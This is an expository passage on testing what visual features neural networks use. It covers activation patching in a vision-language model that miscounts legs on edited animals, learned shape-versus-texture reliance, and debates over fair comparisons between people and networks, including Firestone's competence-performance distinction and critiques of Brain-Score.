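In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only six of the edited ones. It usually gave the animal's usual number of legs for both pictures in a pair.

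The researchers trained a decoder for each layer of the model's language part. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a decoder for one of the middle layers favoured the number actually shown. For a larger version of the model, this happened in 62.5% of such cases. So the models often encoded the extra leg but still answered "two".

To test which activations affected the answer, the researchers ran the model on an ordinary picture and replaced the activations at the last position of the question with those from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the model's scores towards the edited number. Replacing the activations at the final layer, which fully reproduces the response to the edited picture, moved the scores by 0.301 on average. The shift was only 0.067 when they replaced the activations at the start of layer 27, but 0.227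 when they replaced them after that layer's attention step. Most of the picture's influence on the answer therefore arrived during that attention step, late in the model.

This test is stronger than decoding alone because it changes the activations and measures the effect, but it changes them at only one position. The late attention step can collect information from elsewhere in the model, including the positions that represent the image. Zhou and colleagues showed that the earlier copy of the information at the last position had little effect, but the model may still have used other copies.

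They also blurred the pictures in twelve question-answering benchmarks step by step, until no outlines were recognisable. In a benchmark about which objects a picture contains, about half of the answers never changed, and over 90% of those were correct. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the visual detail the question is supposed to test. The model might have used the general colours of the scene, or information from its training about how common different objects are.

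Two other recent studies found similar gaps. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), simple decoders applied to the image part of LLaVA-1.5 could recover every diagram property the researchers tested. For flowcharts, some of this information did not reach the last layer of the language part. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the picture hardly affected a model's output. Decoders trained on the image parts of six models could still tell altered pictures from unaltered ones 72% to 79% of the time. This is weaker evidence of unused knowledge, because detecting that a picture has changed is easier than encoding the detail that the question is about.

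A decoder can also find a feature that isn't in the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that a decoder can recover an object's typical colour from a network's encoding of a greyscale photograph. This could happen because the network encodes that the object is a banana, for instance, and the decoder has learned that bananas are yellow. The study found that object identity explained only part of the result. Removing colour from an image therefore doesn't remove all information about colour from the network, and successful decoding doesn't prove that the network detected colour in the image.

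The outline can affect a layer's activations, and changing those activations can affect the answer, without the outline affecting the answer. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

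### Where does the reliance come from?

If a network relies on outlines, the last step is to show that it learned to. The reliance might come partly from the architecture, which makes some features easier to extract than others even before training.

An untrained network provides a baseline. In the silhouette test by Islam and colleagues, a network with random weights had an overlap of 58.0% and one trained on ImageNet had 79.8%, so training added about 22 points. When they repeated the test during training, the network had made about nine-tenths of this gain after ten of 90 passes through the images. An untrained network can't provide a similar baseline for reliance, because it answers at random and has no accuracy to lose.

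The untrained network can also help predict which features a trained network will rely on. Hermann and Lampinen made images in which colour, shape and texture could each take several values. In untrained versions of both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks relied more on the one that had been easier to decode before training. In cue-conflict tests, ImageNet networks relied more on texture than on shape, so the order depends on the images as well as the architecture.

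Networks sometimes rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. In another experiment, each input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained an easy feature, which could be read with a weighted sum. The other half contained a hard feature, which depended on a combination of digits that were uninformative separately, such as whether two of them differed. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. To measure how much the network relied on each feature, Hermann and Lampinen tested the trained network on data where one of the features no longer predicted the label. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but relied more on the easy one once it agreed with the label 80% of the time.

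Controlled training sets like these can isolate the effect of the labels, because the experimenter decides how well each feature predicts them. This isn't possible with unaltered photographs like those in ImageNet, because nobody knows exactly how often a cat's outline, fur or background predicts the label. The experiment in which networks learned from perturbed photographs with seemingly wrong labels used the same principle, since it made the perturbation the main useful link between image and label.

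Matched retraining keeps the architecture the same and changes the training images, as Geirhos and colleagues did with ResNet-50 and Stylized-ImageNet. Their results showed that the architecture can learn to prefer either texture or shape. The architecture might still influence that preference, for example by needing stronger evidence or more training to use shape.

Hermann and colleagues tested that possibility by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture of the same images, using 5% to 100% of the available training data. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small letters, because both tasks then have the same 26 answers and differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with fewer images and less training. For these images, at least, the architecture did not make shape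 harder to learn than texture.

Each kind of comparison isolates a different influence:

| What the experimenter compares | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| A trained network and its untrained starting point | Training changed what the network encodes |
| The same design, with a feature that does or doesn't predict the label | The network learned to use the feature because it was informative |
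| Different designs with the same images and training | The architecture affects what the network learns |
| Several runs of the same design on the same task | How much results vary by chance |

Networks trained on the same task can differ greatly by chance. When Hermann and Lampinen compared the activations of separate networks trained on the same task, the average correlation was 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for those trained to recognise texture. A difference between two individual networks may therefore not be caused by their design or training images.

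### How to test a claim about learning

To justify the claim that training taught a network to recognise cats by their outlines, an experimenter could combine these methods:

1. Spoil the outlines in several ways, and measure how much accuracy the original network loses. For each method, make control images with the same kind of unfamiliar marks but intact outlines.
2. Remove fur and colour as well, separately and in every combination with the outline. Add cue-conflict images to find out which cue the network prefers when more than one is available.
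3. Train new networks on the images with spoiled outlines, to check that the remaining cues are still enough to identify the animals. If the new networks also fail, the alteration may have destroyed more than the outline.
4. Decode the outline from each layer. Then exchange the relevant activations between real images with different outlines, and see whether the answers change.
5. Build two training sets from the same outlines and furs. In one set, both cues match the label. In the other, fur matches the label and the outline is random. Train several networks of the same design on each set, using the same starting weights for each pair.
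6. Repeat the first step with both groups, using new images that neither group has seen.

The last two steps test the claim about learning most directly. Let L_outline be the accuracy a group loses when the outlines are spoiled, and L_control the accuracy it loses on the control images. Then

learned reliance = (L_outline − L_control) with informative outlines − (L_outline − L_control) with random outlines

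For example, suppose networks trained with informative outlines lose 40 points when the outlines are spoiled and 5 points on the control images, while networks trained with random outlines lose 8 points when the outlines are spoiled and 5 on the control images. The learned reliance is (40 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 32 points. The two groups share an architecture, and their training images contain the same outlines and furs, so the difference most likely arose because the outline predicted the label in only one group's training set.

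A result near zero would be harder to interpret. If fur alone is enough, networks trained with informative outlines might have learned both cues and use fur when the outline is spoiled. The experimenter would then need to repeat the comparison with the fur removed. A positive result would show only that this network design can learn to use outlines from artificial training images. To claim that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses outlines, the experimenter would also need the evidence from the first four steps for that particular network.

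## When is a comparison between people and networks fair?

People and networks are rarely tested under exactly the same conditions, even when they classify the same photographs. A person may see a photograph of a cat for only a fifth of a second. Human eyes also resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze, while a network receives the exact value of every pixel. The network can only give one of the labels from its training, while a person could say "some blurry animal, maybe a cat". If their answers differ, the cause may be these conditions rather than the features they use.

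Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, English speakers lose track of sentences with many nested clauses because their memory is limited, not because they don't know the grammar.

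Psychologists who study babies and animals routinely allow for such limits. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Allowing for limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

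### Matching the conditions

Firestone proposes giving the network human limits, giving people the network's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. One experiment doesn't have to do all three.

Firestone cites the eye-like blur that Elsayed and colleagues added to their networks as an example of giving networks human limits. The adversarial perturbations they then computed influenced people too. But those perturbations were also unusually strong and had to fool ten networks at once, so the blur may not fully explain this effect. Limited eyesight is also unlikely to explain why even large perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people in a later experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

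Zhou and Firestone did the reverse and made people choose among a network's labels. This raised agreement, although the result depended heavily on which labels people could choose from. Firestone also suggests asking people for a ranked list of labels, like the one a network produces. When a network labels a teapot "golf ball" because of its dimpled surface, the mistake is less strange if "golf ball" would have been a person's second choice.

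### The smallest recognisable piece of a photograph

In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people no longer recognised the object. Recognition dropped sharply from one step to the next, and the size of this drop is called the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer models tested on the same crops, which had been chosen by testing people. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

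However, Ullman and colleagues had selected the crops by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with BagNet-33, which uses 33-pixel patches. At each step they kept the crop that the network classified best, stopping when the network's probability for the correct class fell below 0.5 on every smaller or coarser version. On Ullman's photographs, the network's gap averaged 0.99. An earlier version of the study, *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (Borowski, Funke and colleagues, 2019), had found a similarly large gap with a network based on VGG.

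A sudden collapse is therefore not unique to people, but the two gaps measure slightly different things. The human gap compares shares of a group, so it is large only if most people stop recognising the object at the same step. The network's gap compares probabilities from a single network, which can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0 whether or not other networks fail at the same step. The share of many networks that recognise each crop would be closer to the human measure.

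People and networks also needed different crops. Firestone considers this the less important difference, because both might still process their preferred features in the same way. But this difference is the main result for anyone asking whether people and networks use the same features, and giving each their own crops removes it from the comparison. Experimenters should match conditions that could hide a shared feature, such as viewing time, without removing the difference they want to measure.

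Firestone also treats the shape bias of networks trained on stylised images as a sign that CNNs can classify by shape when their training requires it. But retraining produces a different network, so its shape bias isn't evidence of the original network's competence.

### Open and closed outlines

Funke and colleagues also designed a task that seemed to require taking in a whole outline. Each image contained black lines on a grey background. Three to nine straight segments formed a closed or open outline, surrounded by several distractors of one or two segments each. Psychologists believe people judge whether an outline is closed by linking its segments across the image. CNNs seem to depend mainly on local information, so the researchers expected them to struggle.

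The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these images, reaching 99.95% accuracy. People correctly chose which of two images contained the closed outline 88% of the time. Without more training, the network also did well on outlines with more segments, on most curved outlines and on images without distractors. Although it seemed to have learned what "closed" means, its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

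To test whether the task required using the whole outline, the researchers trained BagNet-33 on it. This network can't relate distant parts of an image, yet it was right almost 90% of the time. Maps of the evidence it used showed that it could recognize an open outline from a short segment with a loose end, because only the main outline could have segments shorter than 32 pixels.

ResNet-50 might have used the same clue, but another test suggests that it mostly didn't. When the distractors also had short segments, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 still did well. The researchers had found a feature that was nearly enough to solve the task without the whole outline, but neither that finding nor ResNet-50's high accuracy showed which feature ResNet-50 used.

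ResNet-50's failures are also hard to interpret. Borowski and colleagues stated firmly that it "did not learn this concept", partly because tiny changes in brightness could reverse its answers. In the later version, Funke and colleagues are more cautious and cite Firestone's distinction. The network might encode whether an outline is closed but be unable to apply this to lines unlike those it was trained on.

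### Same or different?

Firestone also describes a difference that seems to survive a fair comparison. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained nine CNNs on a set of 23 visual puzzles made of simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. In one such puzzle, people needed six examples, while the best CNN was no better than chance after a million. Firestone argues that the test was fair. Giving the networks human limits wouldn't close the gap, because people did better. People and networks also chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the images obviously favoured people.

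Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on the puzzles, and it scored above 90% on all 23 with only 28,000 training images. Two of the researchers explain in The Gradient that the earlier networks had between two and six layers, far fewer than networks commonly used to recognise objects. ResNet-50 had also trained on ImageNet first. The earlier choice of network and training had made CNNs in general look incapable of the task.

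With only 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 did worse on the same-different puzzles than on the spatial ones. Firestone mentions the larger networks in a footnote and calls their solution inefficient. Funke and colleagues reply that the number of examples isn't a fair measure, because people have a lifetime of visual experience before they try the puzzles. A person without that experience might also need far more examples for same-different puzzles than for spatial ones.

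ResNet-50's success may not extend far, though. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) and a later response to critics, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues cite experiments in which networks could judge sameness only when the test images resembled the training images. A network can therefore solve these puzzles without learning a general rule for whether two things are the same.

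### Does good prediction mean shared features?

Bowers and colleagues mainly criticise a popular way of ranking networks, in which researchers record how people or monkeys respond to many images, then measure how well each network predicts the responses. Brain-Score, a public ranking, combines predictions of behaviour and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues argue that a high score doesn't show why the predictions succeed. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one although the two work in entirely different ways.

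They also describe an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues that created such a case with networks. It used representational similarity analysis, which first measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images i and j. If this difference is d(i, j), then

similarity score = correlation of d_network(i, j) with d_brain(i, j) over all pairs

Suppose a monkey's brain responses to pictures differ by 0.2 between a cat and a dog, 0.8 between a dog and a car, and 1 between a cat and a car. Someone then adds a small patch to each picture, at position 0 for cats, 1 for dogs and 5 for cars. If a network responds only to the patch's position, its responses to the same pairs differ by 1, 4 and 5. These differences are five times the brain's, so the two sets correlate perfectly, even though the network's responses don't depend on the animals or the car.

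In the real experiment, the patches also predicted each picture's category. When the researchers positioned the patches to mirror the differences in recordings from monkeys, the network scored about as well as one that had trained on ImageNet and then on pictures without patches. Other arrangements lowered the score. Because the researchers chose the positions deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary photographs mislead in this way. But cues also occur together in ordinary photographs. Animals with a cat's outline usually have a cat's fur, so a network that encodes fur could predict brain responses to outlines.

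Bowers and colleagues also point out practical weaknesses. Brain-Score's tests for the inferior temporal cortex relied on only three monkeys. One network scored 0.783 on one test for the first visual area of the brain and 0.245 on another. Some of the original experiments varied one property at a time, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings, but Brain-Score averaged the results and so lost the effect of each change.

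They want researchers to compare how people and networks respond to specific changes. In one of their examples, John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognise objects made of a few lines. The first altered version moved one line from above its neighbour to below it. The second moved two lines, which changed more pixels but kept every line above or below the same neighbours. People often mistook the second version for the original, but rarely mistook the first. CNNs mistook both for the original, even after training on such relations. This result shows that the networks miss a change in relations that people notice, which an overall score would not show.

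### The replies

In a commentary published with the article, Golan, Taylor and colleagues reject the choice between prediction and controlled experiments. A controlled experiment tests a precise question but may miss how vision works in everyday conditions, while a large set of natural images covers more but may not separate rival explanations. They also argue that a failure counts only against the network that failed, because neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. Unlike a theory stated only in words, these models accept any image, so researchers can search for images that expose their faults, as they do with metamers and controversial stimuli.

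DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include creators of Brain-Score, object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model and that experiments with specially designed stimuli cover almost none of the images people can see. They had begun turning the cited experiments into Brain-Score tests. In one test, based on animal silhouettes like those with the lower half flipped, some networks already matched people as closely as the human data allowed. They add that two of the cited papers hadn't compared the networks with people.

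Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues attribute the difference between people and networks to training. People use vision to move around and handle things, and to sit on a chair they need to know its shape, not its upholstery. Networks trained on such tasks might therefore learn to use shape. An experiment that Bowers and colleagues had already described suggests that training is not the whole explanation. People and networks learned new categories that could be identified either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People strongly preferred shape, but the networks relied more on the other feature, even when they started with a shape bias and the researchers froze 49 of their 50 layers. However, Lu and colleagues have since used developmental training to give a ResNet-50 a strong shape bias.

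In their response, Bowers and colleagues say that they never proposed abandoning neural networks, but they reject the demand that every serious model accept photographs as input. Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model, JIM, recognises only simple line drawings, but it captures people's sensitivity to how parts are related. JIM only partly answers the complaint that there are no alternatives, because nobody can check whether its explanation also works for photographs. Bowers and colleagues also maintain that only controlled experiments suggest specific ways to improve a network.

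Later work supports both sides on different points. McNeal and Ratan Murty's 2025 study supports the warning about prediction scores, since it used slight perturbations to tell apart networks with similar scores. But their test was possible only because the networks accept any image. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues show that some networks can use the arrangement of parts, so the failures with line objects don't apply to all networks. Yet none of the networks that Kato, He and colleagues tested in 2026 matched people on every kind of altered image.

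### Which people should be the standard?

The result of a comparison also depends on who takes the test and how long they can look. Firestone suggests showing people images only briefly for a fair comparison with CNNs, which process an image in a single pass. Brief displays make sense for studying the first moments of recognition, but not for deciding whether a program can replace someone who has time to examine a picture. In the *HumanVQA* experiments, about twice as many vision-language models beat hurried viewers as beat unhurried ones.

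Adults may not be the right standard. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score, despite having a human brain. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a system sees in a non-human way.

Children are especially useful for questions about learning. Adults have seen countless drawings, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so adults might recognise line drawings better than networks do just because they have had more practice. Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that infants recognise line drawings the first time they see any, although the evidence comes from a 1962 study of a single child. They also cite Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) for the finding that children, like adults, differ from networks in relying on shape. If young children already show the adult pattern, that pattern can't require decades of practice,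 though a few years of seeing and handling objects could still explain it.

Whichever group researchers choose, they should measure its performance instead of assuming that people are always right. In the closed-outline task, for example, people were wrong about 12% of the time. Firestone also warns against comparing machines in poor conditions with people at their best.

### Can matching answers prove a shared mechanism?

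The value of a match depends on how likely it would be if the person and the network used different features:

strength of evidence = P(match if features are shared) / P(match if features differ)

On ordinary cat photographs, outline and fur both indicate a cat. The two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of about 1.06, so a match provides almost no evidence. On images where outline and fur disagree, they might be 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9. Bowers and colleagues call for such "severe" tests, which a model is likely to fail if it is wrong in the relevant way. Passing many different severe tests can make a shared feature very likely, but some untested feature might still explain the same answers.

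Even when a person and a network depend on the same feature, such as an outline, they may extract it in different ways. Funke and colleagues give an example from another kind of vision experiment. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture of coloured rings seems to turn, and Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reproduced the effect in a neural network. In people, the illusion requires small eye movements or blinks. The network had nothing equivalent, so its mechanism had to be different even though its output matched human perception. Finding this difference required separate experiments on what causes the illusion in people, because the match alone couldn't have revealed it.
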